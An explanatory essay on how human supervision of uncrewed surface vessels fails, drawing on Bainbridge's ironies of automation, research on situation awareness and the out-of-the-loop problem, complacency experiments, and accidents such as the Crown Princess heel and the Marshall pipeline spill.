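# How human supervision of uncrewed vessels fails: the ironies of automation and the loss of situation awareness

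## The operator's job when vessels steer themselves

An uncrewed vessel is a ship or boat with nobody aboard to navigate it. Automation steers it, a person steers it remotely, or the two share the work. In nearly every case an operator, often ashore in a remote operations centre (ROC), supervises the vessel and has to step in when the automation cannot cope. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined this kind of job long before it existed at sea, mostly in process plants and cockpits. They found that people do it badly in fairly predictable ways. Operators lose track of the situation, miss rare events, misjudge what the automation is doing, and are handed control late, when their skills have weakened from lack of practice.

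### The US Navy's vessels in 2026

Supervising uncrewed vessels is about to become a more common job, at least in the US Navy. *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Navy will buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies. The first should arrive by the end of fiscal year 2027, on 30 September 2027. Before making the awards, the Navy tested at sea how well the companies' vessels perceived their surroundings, whether they navigated by the international collision rules, and whether they could complete a long mission. None of these tests concerns the people who will supervise the vessels, though the list may be incomplete, since Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) says the tests covered these capabilities "among other things".

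On 14 October 2026, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said that the carrier strike group of USS Theodore Roosevelt was the first to deploy with a medium uncrewed surface vessel. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy would not say which vessel it was. *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (Naval Today, 2026) identifies it as Seahawk, citing the manufacturer, Leidos, which had announced in September that Seahawk was operating with the group. That is probably right, though a Leidos source referred Vincent's question to the Navy in October.

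The uncrewed trimaran Seahawk is a convenient example because its abilities are fairly well described in public. It weighs 145 long tons fully loaded, and Leidos designed it to run for months without a crew or routine maintenance. The Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1 operates it, according to a photo caption in Harper's *Navy prepares to add new sea drones and vendors to online marketplace* (2026).

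### An ordinary watch

Suppose an operator ashore begins a watch over Seahawk in open water. We can take the vessel's capabilities from Leidos's own list, but the consoles are easier to describe from civil control centres, which outside researchers have visited.

The route is already in the system as a series of waypoints, positions the vessel must pass in order, and keep-out zones. Seahawk follows the waypoints, avoids the zones, and manoeuvres around other traffic under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). If the main communications link fails, control can continue over another. Naval Today also reports that Seahawk has followed its waypoints without GPS and stayed on track when the signal returned. Some uncrewed vessels can also hold position. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in a Norwegian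 harbour of a vessel that does this by dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the thrusters to counter wind and current.

For most of the watch, the operator has nothing to steer but a lot to monitor. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* describes how MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed cargo ships, planned for sensors to report the state of the ship, the wind and waves, the engine's performance and the radar traffic. Operators in real centres have even more to look at. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits to ferries and shore centres, mostly in the Nordic countries, and on the experience of 44 mariners, engineers and other specialists. One centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation. Another spread navigation, power management, alarms, camera pictures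 and communications over several displays that did not all work the same way. On one hybrid ferry, the engineers estimated that nearly half of the alarms were false, mostly because battery sensors had failed.

The operator can move a waypoint, order a new speed or tell the vessel to stop, and on many systems can take the controls directly. In the Norwegian trial, a joystick at the shore workstation overrode the software immediately. Most centres still give each operator one vessel, though Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the Norwegian company Massterly has supervised three at a time in a trial.

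Engineers call this work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, but does not steer continuously. Thomas Sheridan, who did much to establish the idea, divided the supervisor's work into five parts in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992): planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened. On Seahawk, planning and teaching consist of setting waypoints and keep-out zones, and both may be finished before the watch begins. The operator then spends the watch monitoring and may never need to intervene, but an intervention may be the only part of the watch that matters. *From captain to button-presser*, an interview study with five operators of newly automated ferries, shows that this division of labour is not limited to uncrewed vessels. On those ferries, software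 navigates while people manage the software and stand ready to take control.

Control can pass to the operator in two ways. In a handover, the automation starts the change. For example, when salt crusts over a camera lens, the software detects the loss and an alarm calls the operator. In a takeover, the operator starts the change after noticing a problem. For example, a fishing boat ahead may be towing a long net that the software doesn't account for, so no alarm sounds. A takeover is harder for the operator, who has to discover the problem before acting on it.

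Owners and regulators also set a vessel's limits in advance. The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which a vessel and its operators are approved to work as planned. For a vessel like Seahawk, it might specify a maximum sea state, a minimum visibility, a working radar and at least one live link to shore. A vessel that cannot continue normally enters a fallback state, a planned condition of lower risk such as stopping or holding position. A 2024 draft of the international code for autonomous ships, which Christensen and colleagues quote, requires a ship that leaves its envelope to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the finished code in May 2026, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*.

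What counts as "lower risk" depends on where the vessel is. A small craft can stop fairly safely in an empty bay, but in a shipping lane it would become an obstacle. Christensen and colleagues built their system for this problem. When something in the camera picture looks unfamiliar, such as a boat on fire or a flag that warns of divers, an AI model that interprets images selects either holding position or one short, cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked. The vessel keeps to that choice until the alert clears or the operator takes over. They tested the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes and ran the whole sequence live on the water. The system was a proof of concept that used only cameras as sensors, so the tests show that such a fallback can work in a harbour but provide little evidence about the open sea.

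### Four stages of automation

A single level can't describe how automated Seahawk is. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage a little, a lot or not at all, regardless of the other three. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens admitted that human thinking is messier than this, but the scheme has lasted well as a way of describing machines.

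Here is how three arrangements divide the job of avoiding another ship.

| Stage | Crewed ship on autopilot | Uncrewed vessel following its route | Uncrewed vessel under joystick control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar finds other ships; the officer also looks out of the window | Sensors | Sensors; the operator picks which pictures to watch |
| Analysing it | Radar computer works out how close each ship will pass; the officer judges what that means | Software | Software calculates; the operator judges |
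| Choosing an action | Officer | Software | Operator |
| Carrying it out | Autopilot holds the heading the officer sets | Software | Thrusters and rudder follow the joystick |

To rate the level of automation at each stage, the three authors started from a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale fits the third stage best. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

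One vessel can operate at several of these levels at once, even within a single stage. In the Norwegian system, the fallback manoeuvre is at about level 7, because the software acts and alerts the operator, who can then override it. The draft code forbids the navigation system to change the voyage plan without approval, so for that task the same software is at level 5 at most. An operator who describes the vessel as "autonomous" overlooks this difference, which matters when deciding whether to wait for the software or act.

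Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and did not think that more automation was better. The third row of the table suggests why. An officer on a crewed ship has to notice a crossing ship before ordering a turn, whereas Seahawk's software can make the turn even if nobody ashore has noticed the other ship.

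### Situation awareness

That operator lacks situation awareness. The human factors engineer Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Its three levels are perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

Say Seahawk is heading north at 10 knots. A cargo ship 6 nautical miles to the north-east is heading west, also at 10 knots.

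At the level of perception, the operator notices the radar contact and reads its range, bearing and speed. At the level of understanding, the operator recognises that a falling range and a constant bearing are the classic sign of a collision course, and that Seahawk must give way under the COLREGs because the cargo ship is on its starboard (right-hand) side. At the level of projection, the operator works out that each vessel is about 4.2 miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will meet there in roughly 25 minutes unless one of them changes course or speed. If Seahawk turns to starboard in good time, it will pass behind the cargo ship, but the operator should also check whether that turn leads into a keep-out zone or towards a third vessel.

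Each level can fail separately. An operator busy with an alarm may never see the contact. Another may see it but mistake its steady bearing for a sign that nothing is changing. A third may understand that the ships are on a collision course but wrongly think there is an hour to spare. The levels also influence one another in both directions. For example, an officer who expects a ferry at a certain hour will look for it and find it sooner.

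A supervisor must also be aware of the automation, including whether the software has detected the cargo ship, whether it classes the encounter as a crossing, and when it will turn the vessel. An officer who plans the turn on a crewed bridge doesn't need this information. The supervisor needs it to decide whether to intervene, and can't get it from the radar picture alone.

Endsley's theory of situation awareness does not require the operator to be on the scene, but *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that most research on situation awareness has assumed that the operator is there. Findings about operators on a ship's bridge therefore may not apply to operators ashore.

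### What a remote operator cannot sense

A bridge officer gets a great deal of information without trying, from the motion of the deck and the sound of the engine. Engineers told Man and Persson that they catch developing faults by odd sounds and smells, such as burning insulation, before any alarm goes off. A shore centre gets none of this information unless someone has fitted a sensor for it and displayed the reading on a screen. The ferries in that study at least had people aboard who could report a problem by telephone, but Seahawk has nobody aboard to notice one.

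Some designers are trying to restore part of this. In Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, Alexey Gusev, a doctoral researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a workstation that uses sound and movement to make operators feel present on the vessel. Only an experiment can show whether feeling present helps operators detect faults sooner.

A remote operator also has a narrower view. An officer on board can turn around, or walk out to the bridge wing and judge by eye the angle at which another ship is lying. Cameras show only the directions they are pointed in, and the mariners in Man and Persson's study listed judging visual angles among the things that remote work takes away. They also said they missed the informal dealings that crews have with nearby vessels.

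These are reports of what experienced people believe they rely on. The study did not measure how much worse anyone performs without those things, and both authors work for the engineering company ABB. Many of the centres are still being developed, so some of the difficulties are ones people expect but have not yet met. I would still take the engineers' point about sounds and smells seriously, because it is based on faults they have caught.

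Delay is easier to quantify. Pictures and readings take time to reach the shore, and commands take time to travel back. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvring. At 10 knots a vessel covers about 5 metres in a second, so the operator is correcting a position the vessel has already left. That distance is negligible when the cargo ship is 25 minutes away, but beside a quay or another hull it can be the entire safety margin.

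Sometimes the link fails completely, as it did at one centre while the researchers were visiting. Seahawk has alternative links, but if they fail too, the operator cannot send commands and has only the vessel's last known position, which becomes increasingly out of date.

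## Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The standard explanation of why people struggle to supervise automation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor an industrial process from a control room, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. By late 2016, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the five-page paper, according to Barry Strauch (2017).

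Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what is expected. Engineers automate a plant partly to make it depend less on its operators. The central irony is that the more advanced the control system is, the more the plant may depend on them.

### What designers leave to the operator

A designer may think of operators as unreliable and inefficient, and try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge found two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. She acknowledged that she had little data to back this up. People who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, because some kinds of error are more likely to get reported than others and experts disagree about where an error began.

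The other irony is that the designer still leaves the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them or because together they make a sensible job. On a vessel like Seahawk, they include dealing with a crusted camera lens and a fishing boat with a long net.

What remains is mostly monitoring the automation and, if it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

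### Taking over

Bainbridge gave three separate reasons why an operator who has been monitoring will take over badly.

The first concerns manual skill. Studies had compared experienced and inexperienced process operators as they moved a plant from one steady level of output to another. The experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while under the inexperienced ones it swung above and below the target. Experts know roughly what an adjustment will do before they make it. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades with disuse, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. Such an operator has to wait for feedback, and can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Each clumsy correction also needs another one, which adds to the work. When an operator has to take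 over, something has probably gone wrong already and the usual actions may not be enough, so she wrote that the operator arguably needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

Knowledge in long-term memory has a similar weakness, because people retrieve it easily only if they use it often. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, an operator has to work out a new strategy from an understanding of how the plant behaves. People acquire this understanding by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because trainees who never apply a theory won't understand or remember much of it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on monitors who had learned their skills as manual operators, and that the next generation would never have worked by hand. A remote operations centre that hires experienced ships' officers also benefits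 from skills learned through hands-on work, but only for as long as there are crewed ships to train them.

Her third point is about working storage, her term for the running picture of the process that an operator keeps in mind. It consists more of conclusions the operator has already drawn than of raw readings. These conclusions include what the plant will do next and what to do about it. The picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over from automation in a hurry doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with very little information.

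### Monitoring

Bainbridge thought that people could not monitor properly either. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself fails, which is also a rare event, and operators will not check equipment carefully if it has worked acceptably for a long time. The traditional way to hold operators' attention is to make them keep a written log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

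Even an alert operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why that judgement should be good enough to overrule them.

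The job is also unpleasant, since it is very boring but carries great responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge's advice on who should respond to a failure depends mainly on how much time there is. She did not conclude that engineers should stop automating. The table sets out her advice and adds examples at sea that are not hers.

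| Situation | What she recommended | A possible case at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically | A small craft stops in an empty bay |
| There are several minutes to spare | Let the operator work out what is happening and then act | Another ship is on a collision course, 25 minutes away |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Drill the operator's responses, and automate any steps the operator has no time for | The steering fails in a channel |
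| There are only a few seconds and no warning | Respond automatically; if no reliable response exists and a failure would cost too much, do not build the system | A thruster fails beside a quay |

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift to maintain their skills. If that isn't possible, they need a simulator. Operators can learn how the process behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has anticipated, so training should also include practice in solving problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

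For monitoring, Bainbridge recommended alarms and, if necessary, further alarms to check them, though she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would only confuse people. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections, and when it reached its limit, the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered only after the aircraft had come within seconds of hitting the sea. A ship's autopilot could hide a weakening thruster in much the same way.

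Bainbridge wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

### What she showed and what she argued

Bainbridge reported no experiment, and her support varies from point to point. She drew on several studies for the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators and for the decline of attention, although "impossible" is a strong word for a decline. In 1983 she argued, without citing evidence, that experts lose their manual skill when they only monitor, which is the claim that connects the first finding to automation. It is plausible, and researchers have since measured it. Her worry about the next generation was a prediction, and her night shift example is an anecdote.

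Some of the studies Bainbridge cites are more favorable to automation than her paper's reputation suggests. A preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues linked low stress and good health to processes that were easy to control, whether people or adequate automation controlled them. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better results on a single, simple control task, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concludes cautiously that automating a process does not *necessarily* remove the difficulties.

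### The argument applied to cargo ships

Her reasoning can be restated as six premises:

1. Designers cannot automate everything, so some tasks fall to a person.
2. That person mostly monitors, and people are poor at noticing rare faults.
3. The person cannot fully check a computer that decides faster and on more information.
4. Skill and knowledge fade without practice, or never form.
5. Someone who has not been in control lacks a current picture of the situation and needs time to build one.
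6. The call to take over tends to come when something has gone wrong, so the work is then harder than usual.

If all six are true, better automation will make interventions rarer but each one harder. The six don't all apply equally well to someone supervising cargo ships from shore.

The premise about leftover tasks applies almost unchanged to uncrewed vessels. *Design for resilient human-system interaction in autonomy* describes the shore control centre as mainly a back-up for problems that the navigation software cannot solve. The difficulty of noticing rare faults also remains, since it has to do with people rather than with what they are watching. Alarms may help less than they should, because false ones give operators reason to doubt the next. Nearly half the alarms were false on the hybrid ferry that Man and Persson described.

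Whether operators' skills fade depends on how a company divides up the voyage. In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) assumed that a ship would cross the ocean by itself and that a shore operator would take over at some point before the port approach. Operators who did this routinely would get something very like the hands-on period that Bainbridge recommended. Under another plan mentioned in the paper, a crew boards the ship before it reaches port, so the shore operator gets no practice. Even regular port approaches would give operators practice with a ship in working order, not with a faulty one.

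Checking the computer's decisions should be easier at sea than in a chemical plant, where the controller may adjust many variables at once. In open water, a ship's software makes a few large decisions, minutes apart, under collision rules that the operator also knows. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote operators remain able to verify the system's performance independently. That seems realistic for a single crossing ship if the screen shows what the software has detected and what it plans to do. It is much less realistic to verify how the software interprets thousands of camera images.

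The need for time is also less of a problem, at least in open water. If a cargo ship on a collision course is 25 minutes away, the operator has about as long as Bainbridge's manual operators took to get a feel for their plant, and a few ships should be simpler to grasp than a chemical plant. But the operator can't use all 25 minutes, because the turn to avoid a collision has to start well before the ships would meet, and a large ship is slow to turn and slower to stop. In a narrow channel, the operator may have hardly any time.

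The last premise, that operators must take over when the work is hardest, applies more strongly to an uncrewed ship than to a plant, because nobody is aboard. Kirsty Lynch notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that operators ashore depend more on the technology because they lack the physical cues of being aboard. If that technology fails, they have little else to go on, whereas an operator in a plant can usually send somebody to look at a pump.

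An accident in process control shows how much that can matter. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. As Strauch recounts, alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the cause was a column separation, a break in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. The remedy for that is more pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out of the broken pipe. They called in supervisors, who accepted the same wrong explanation. The pipeline had spilled over 800,000 gallons by the time a company employee at the site of the rupture corrected them, more than 17 hours later, and an uncrewed ship in mid-ocean would have no employee there to do the same.

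An uncrewed vessel also has no one aboard to do the physical work. When cargo caught fire on the container ship Charlotte Maersk in July 2010, the crew rigged hoses, cooled the surrounding area and opened containers to put out small fires inside them. Even with help from other ships and an aircraft, they took at least 24 hours to get the fire under control. Wróbel and colleagues judged that putting it out by remote control would have been nearly impossible. The operator's skill and awareness would hardly matter, because an operator could understand the fire perfectly and still have no means of fighting it.

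### Whether anyone has resolved the ironies

Strauch concluded that the ironies were still unresolved after more than three decades and would probably remain so. No developer can guarantee that a system will be free of unexpected faults, so regulators, companies and the public will keep demanding that a person be available, and that person will still have the problems Bainbridge described. Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and took part in its investigations of the 747SP, the pipeline and his maritime case, the cruise ship Crown Princess.

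The captain of the Crown Princess and his deputy, the staff captain, had set the ship's automatic navigation system for a sea state that did not match the real one, and the ship began to wander off its heading. Alarms warned that the system had reached its steering limit. To silence them, the two officers raised the limit, which allowed the system to swing the rudder further. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the second mate, who didn't know about the settings, took manual control and steered the ship into wider and wider swings until it heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

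Bainbridge predicted that an operator who takes over may make the process oscillate, and Strauch says that events followed her prediction almost exactly. But this doesn't show which of her reasons applied. Strauch gives no evidence that the mate's steering skills had deteriorated. The mate had just taken control of a ship whose behaviour he didn't understand, and that might be enough to explain what happened. Strauch also chose the accidents because they illustrate the ironies, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

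He identified further ironies. Designers keep adding functions operators don't need, and companies don't train people to use them all, so somebody can be fully qualified on a system and still not understand it. The Crown Princess officers, for example, had more navigation settings than they could master in the training they received.

Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, were more hopeful. They agreed the ironies persisted, and blamed this on a failure to give operators the resources their role requires. But they thought people could overcome them, with solutions that depend on the size, complexity and speed of the system. They studied high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. A person needs at least 150 milliseconds to respond to a simple signal, and in that time a trading system could make thousands of trades.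 In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that lost it $440 million. The operator of a cargo ship has much more time to respond. On speed alone, shipping ought to be one of the easier places to make supervision work, though giving each operator several ships would remove part of that advantage.

### The objection from total safety

This may not matter much if automation prevents more accidents than it causes. Strauch himself noted that two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States in 1983, whereas by 2017 the country had gone four years without a fatal commercial jet accident. Cockpits became far more automated over that period.

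Accidents can fall even as operators get worse at handling dangerous situations. Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangerous situations a year and its crews mishandle 10 per cent of them, causing 10 accidents. Automation then deals with 80 of those situations and leaves 20 to operators ashore, who are out of practice. If they mishandle 30 per cent, there are 6 accidents. They would have to mishandle half of their 20 situations for the total to return to 10.

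The invented numbers show only that the objection is coherent. The best real figures for shipping come from a study of 14,887 serious accidents between 2000 and 2018. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) estimated that taking the crews off all cargo ships shorter than 120 metres would cut deaths in shipping accidents by 47.4 per cent, or about 83 a year, even if the ships had as many accidents as before. If the crews stayed aboard and automation prevented all of those ships' collisions and groundings, deaths would fall by at most 12.8 per cent, or about 22 a year.

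Most of the benefit therefore comes from having no one aboard who could be killed. That is a strong argument for uncrewed ships, and it hardly depends on how well people supervise them. But it covers only the people who would have been aboard. A poorly supervised ship can still run down a fishing boat, and if accidents became more frequent, more ships and cargo would be lost.

Wróbel and two colleagues reviewed reports of 100 real accidents and assessed what would have changed if each ship had been uncrewed. They judged the accident less likely in 47 cases and more likely in 16. The improvement was greatest for collisions, 16 of 19 of which might not have happened. Once an accident had begun, though, the damage would often have been greater without a crew, including in 16 of 24 fires and 6 of 9 floodings. Such ships did not yet exist, and the researchers rated only about 30 per cent of their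 judgements as having low uncertainty.

All these figures are compatible with Bainbridge's argument. She claimed that automation need not remove the difficulties and can make the operator's remaining work harder, not that it increases the total number of accidents. Strauch attributes part of the improvement in aviation safety to better training and procedures, and to systems that warn pilots in good time about high ground or other aircraft. Those measures help the person who has to intervene, as Bainbridge wanted.

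The figures for ships also leave out some of what crews do. De Vos and colleagues point out that a system failure the crew fixes usually goes unreported, while one the crew fails to fix may be recorded as human error. Nobody knows the total number of dangerous situations, so the share that crews mishandle may be much smaller than accident reports suggest. Remote operation would also add new dangerous situations, such as a lost link. Wróbel and colleagues assumed that the ship's systems would detect unexpected situations "in ample time" for the operator ashore, an assumption they called somewhat idealistic. Bainbridge's operators get into trouble when that warning comes late or not at all.

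## How operators lose situation awareness while the automation works

Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only been monitoring a process lacks a current picture of it when they have to take over. Researchers have since measured this effect and named it the out-of-the-loop problem, where the loop is the cycle of reading the displays, deciding, acting and seeing the result. People who have been watching automation do a task intervene more slowly and less well than people who have been doing it themselves. Operators drop out of the loop while the automation is working properly, and often don't notice until it stops working properly.

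### How the picture goes out of date

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, wrote that automation moves people into roles that don't suit them. They supervise a computer, monitor for rare events, or accept and reject another controller's actions. They begin to lose awareness because they don't act directly on the process in any of these roles.

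An operator can accept a turn by Seahawk without the reasoning an officer must do before ordering one. Operators also tend to check readings less often when no decision depends on them. Suppose Seahawk is holding position and its cameras can make out a small motorboat 2 nautical miles away. At 20 knots, the boat covers that distance in six minutes, so an operator who looks at the pictures every ten minutes could miss its whole approach.

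Operators also get poorer feedback. Someone who steers a ship learns from each order whether the ship is responding as it should, while a supervisor sees only what the designer chose to display. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people aboard. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. They relied on a warning system to alert them to such mistakes, but it had failed, so it stayed silent, just as it would have if the flaps and slats had been set.

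After that, the operator is relying on outdated information. Someone who saw the cargo ship heading west ten minutes ago will probably assume it still is. If it has since turned south, the operator will be wrong about where it is and where it is going, without sensing that the information is out of date.

Failures at the three levels of awareness call for different remedies. An alarm might help an operator who has missed the other ship because they don't look often enough. It may do little for one who has already seen the contact on the radar but not understood what it means. An operator who fails to predict how the situation will develop may need to see what the software plans to do next.

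### Seeing without understanding

The experiment that did most to establish this account was about driving. Endsley and her colleague Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored rules. They compared five arrangements:

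- The person decided alone.
- The system recommended a choice and the person decided.
- The system chose, but acted only if the person agreed.
- The system chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The system chose and acted alone.

Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation slowed people less. Endsley and Kiris also tested awareness with questions. The people with automation knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others, but understood less of what those facts meant for the journey.

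Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this pattern was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in the information but did nothing with it. If the participants had simply stopped looking, they should have got the basic facts wrong. In an ROC, eye-tracking data showing an operator looking at the radar would therefore not prove that the operator understood the traffic.

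The measured harm was slower decisions in a simplified task, which would matter mainly where an operator has little time to spare.

The part of the task a person keeps also seems to matter. Peter Hancock's *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2013) describes a simulated flight in which pilots tracked a course and monitored gauges by hand while automation helped with targeting. In one condition the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In another the computer did the first two steps and the pilot released the weapon. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster on the monitoring task, even though that task was manual in both conditions. Performing that one small action apparently kept them more engaged with the rest of the work.

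Kaber and Endsley looked more systematically for the best division of work between person and computer. They split a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels of automation by giving each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty university students then had to eliminate coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen, earning rewards for each box they eliminated and penalties for each one they missed. There were always too many boxes, so the students needed a strategy. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to work by hand.

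While the automation worked, the students did best when they made the plans and the computer carried them out. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions was extra work. The fuller account of the experiment, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reports that leaving implementation to the computer, which had helped most in normal running, made students worse at recovering when the automation failed.

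The students had higher awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the options, whereas automated decisions reduced understanding in the earlier car journey experiment. The box task was frantic, so handing over some decisions may have freed attention for the rest of the screen. An operator in open water has plenty of attention to spare and is probably more like the car navigators, but the same operator in a crowded strait might benefit from some help with decisions.

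### Complacency

Researchers call it complacency when operators check automation less often than its reliability warrants. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In a simple flight simulation, participants kept a marker on target and managed the fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed an engine fault, which the participant was supposed to catch.

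The automation caught a constant share of faults for one group of people, while for another its reliability switched between high and low. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected roughly a third of the faults it missed, compared with roughly four-fifths in the variable group. This is a difficult result for engineers, who want systems to perform consistently.

When people had only the gauges to watch, the effect disappeared and they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could spot the failures, but they gave the automated task too little attention when they had other work to do. An operator with one vessel and nothing else to do might catch most sensor faults, at least early in a watch. The ferry engineers in Man and Persson's study, with their frequent false alarms, seem much closer to the people with three jobs. The experiment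 also packed many failures into a short time. At sea a failure may come once in months, so operators have far more experience of the automation being right.

The term "complacency" is easy to overuse. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent. Nobody can watch everything, so an operator who divides their attention sensibly will still miss some things. If a sensor fails once a year, an operator who checks it every hour is hardly complacent, but may still notice the failure 59 minutes late. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then record how often they did, and accident investigators can rarely do either.

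### The trade-off between routine and failure performance

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the experimental conditions by degree of automation, which rises when automation covers later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had lower situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed.

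Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because, just as a taller tree falls harder, operators perform worse when a more automated system fails. The effect was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. At sea, a radar computer that works out how close another ship will pass only analyses information. Seahawk's software carries more risk because it selects the turn and makes it.

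Automating action selection can still make the system safer overall if failures are rare enough. But a trial without failures will make the most automated design look best.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted whether the effect would hold outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested it with professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect.

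Several things could explain the difference:

- Professional operators already have a detailed understanding of their plant. A student who has just learned a game has little to fall back on when the automation stops.
- Control rooms have alarms, written procedures and colleagues. A crew member who has lost track of the situation can ask another.
- Plants often change slowly, so operators may have time to rebuild their picture before it affects the result.
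- Professional crews are scarce and complex scenarios vary a lot, so a real effect can be hard to detect. Failing to find a trade-off is weaker evidence than finding that there is none.
- More automation may not have changed what the operators actually did by very much. If it gives little routine benefit, there is no reason to expect much loss when it fails.

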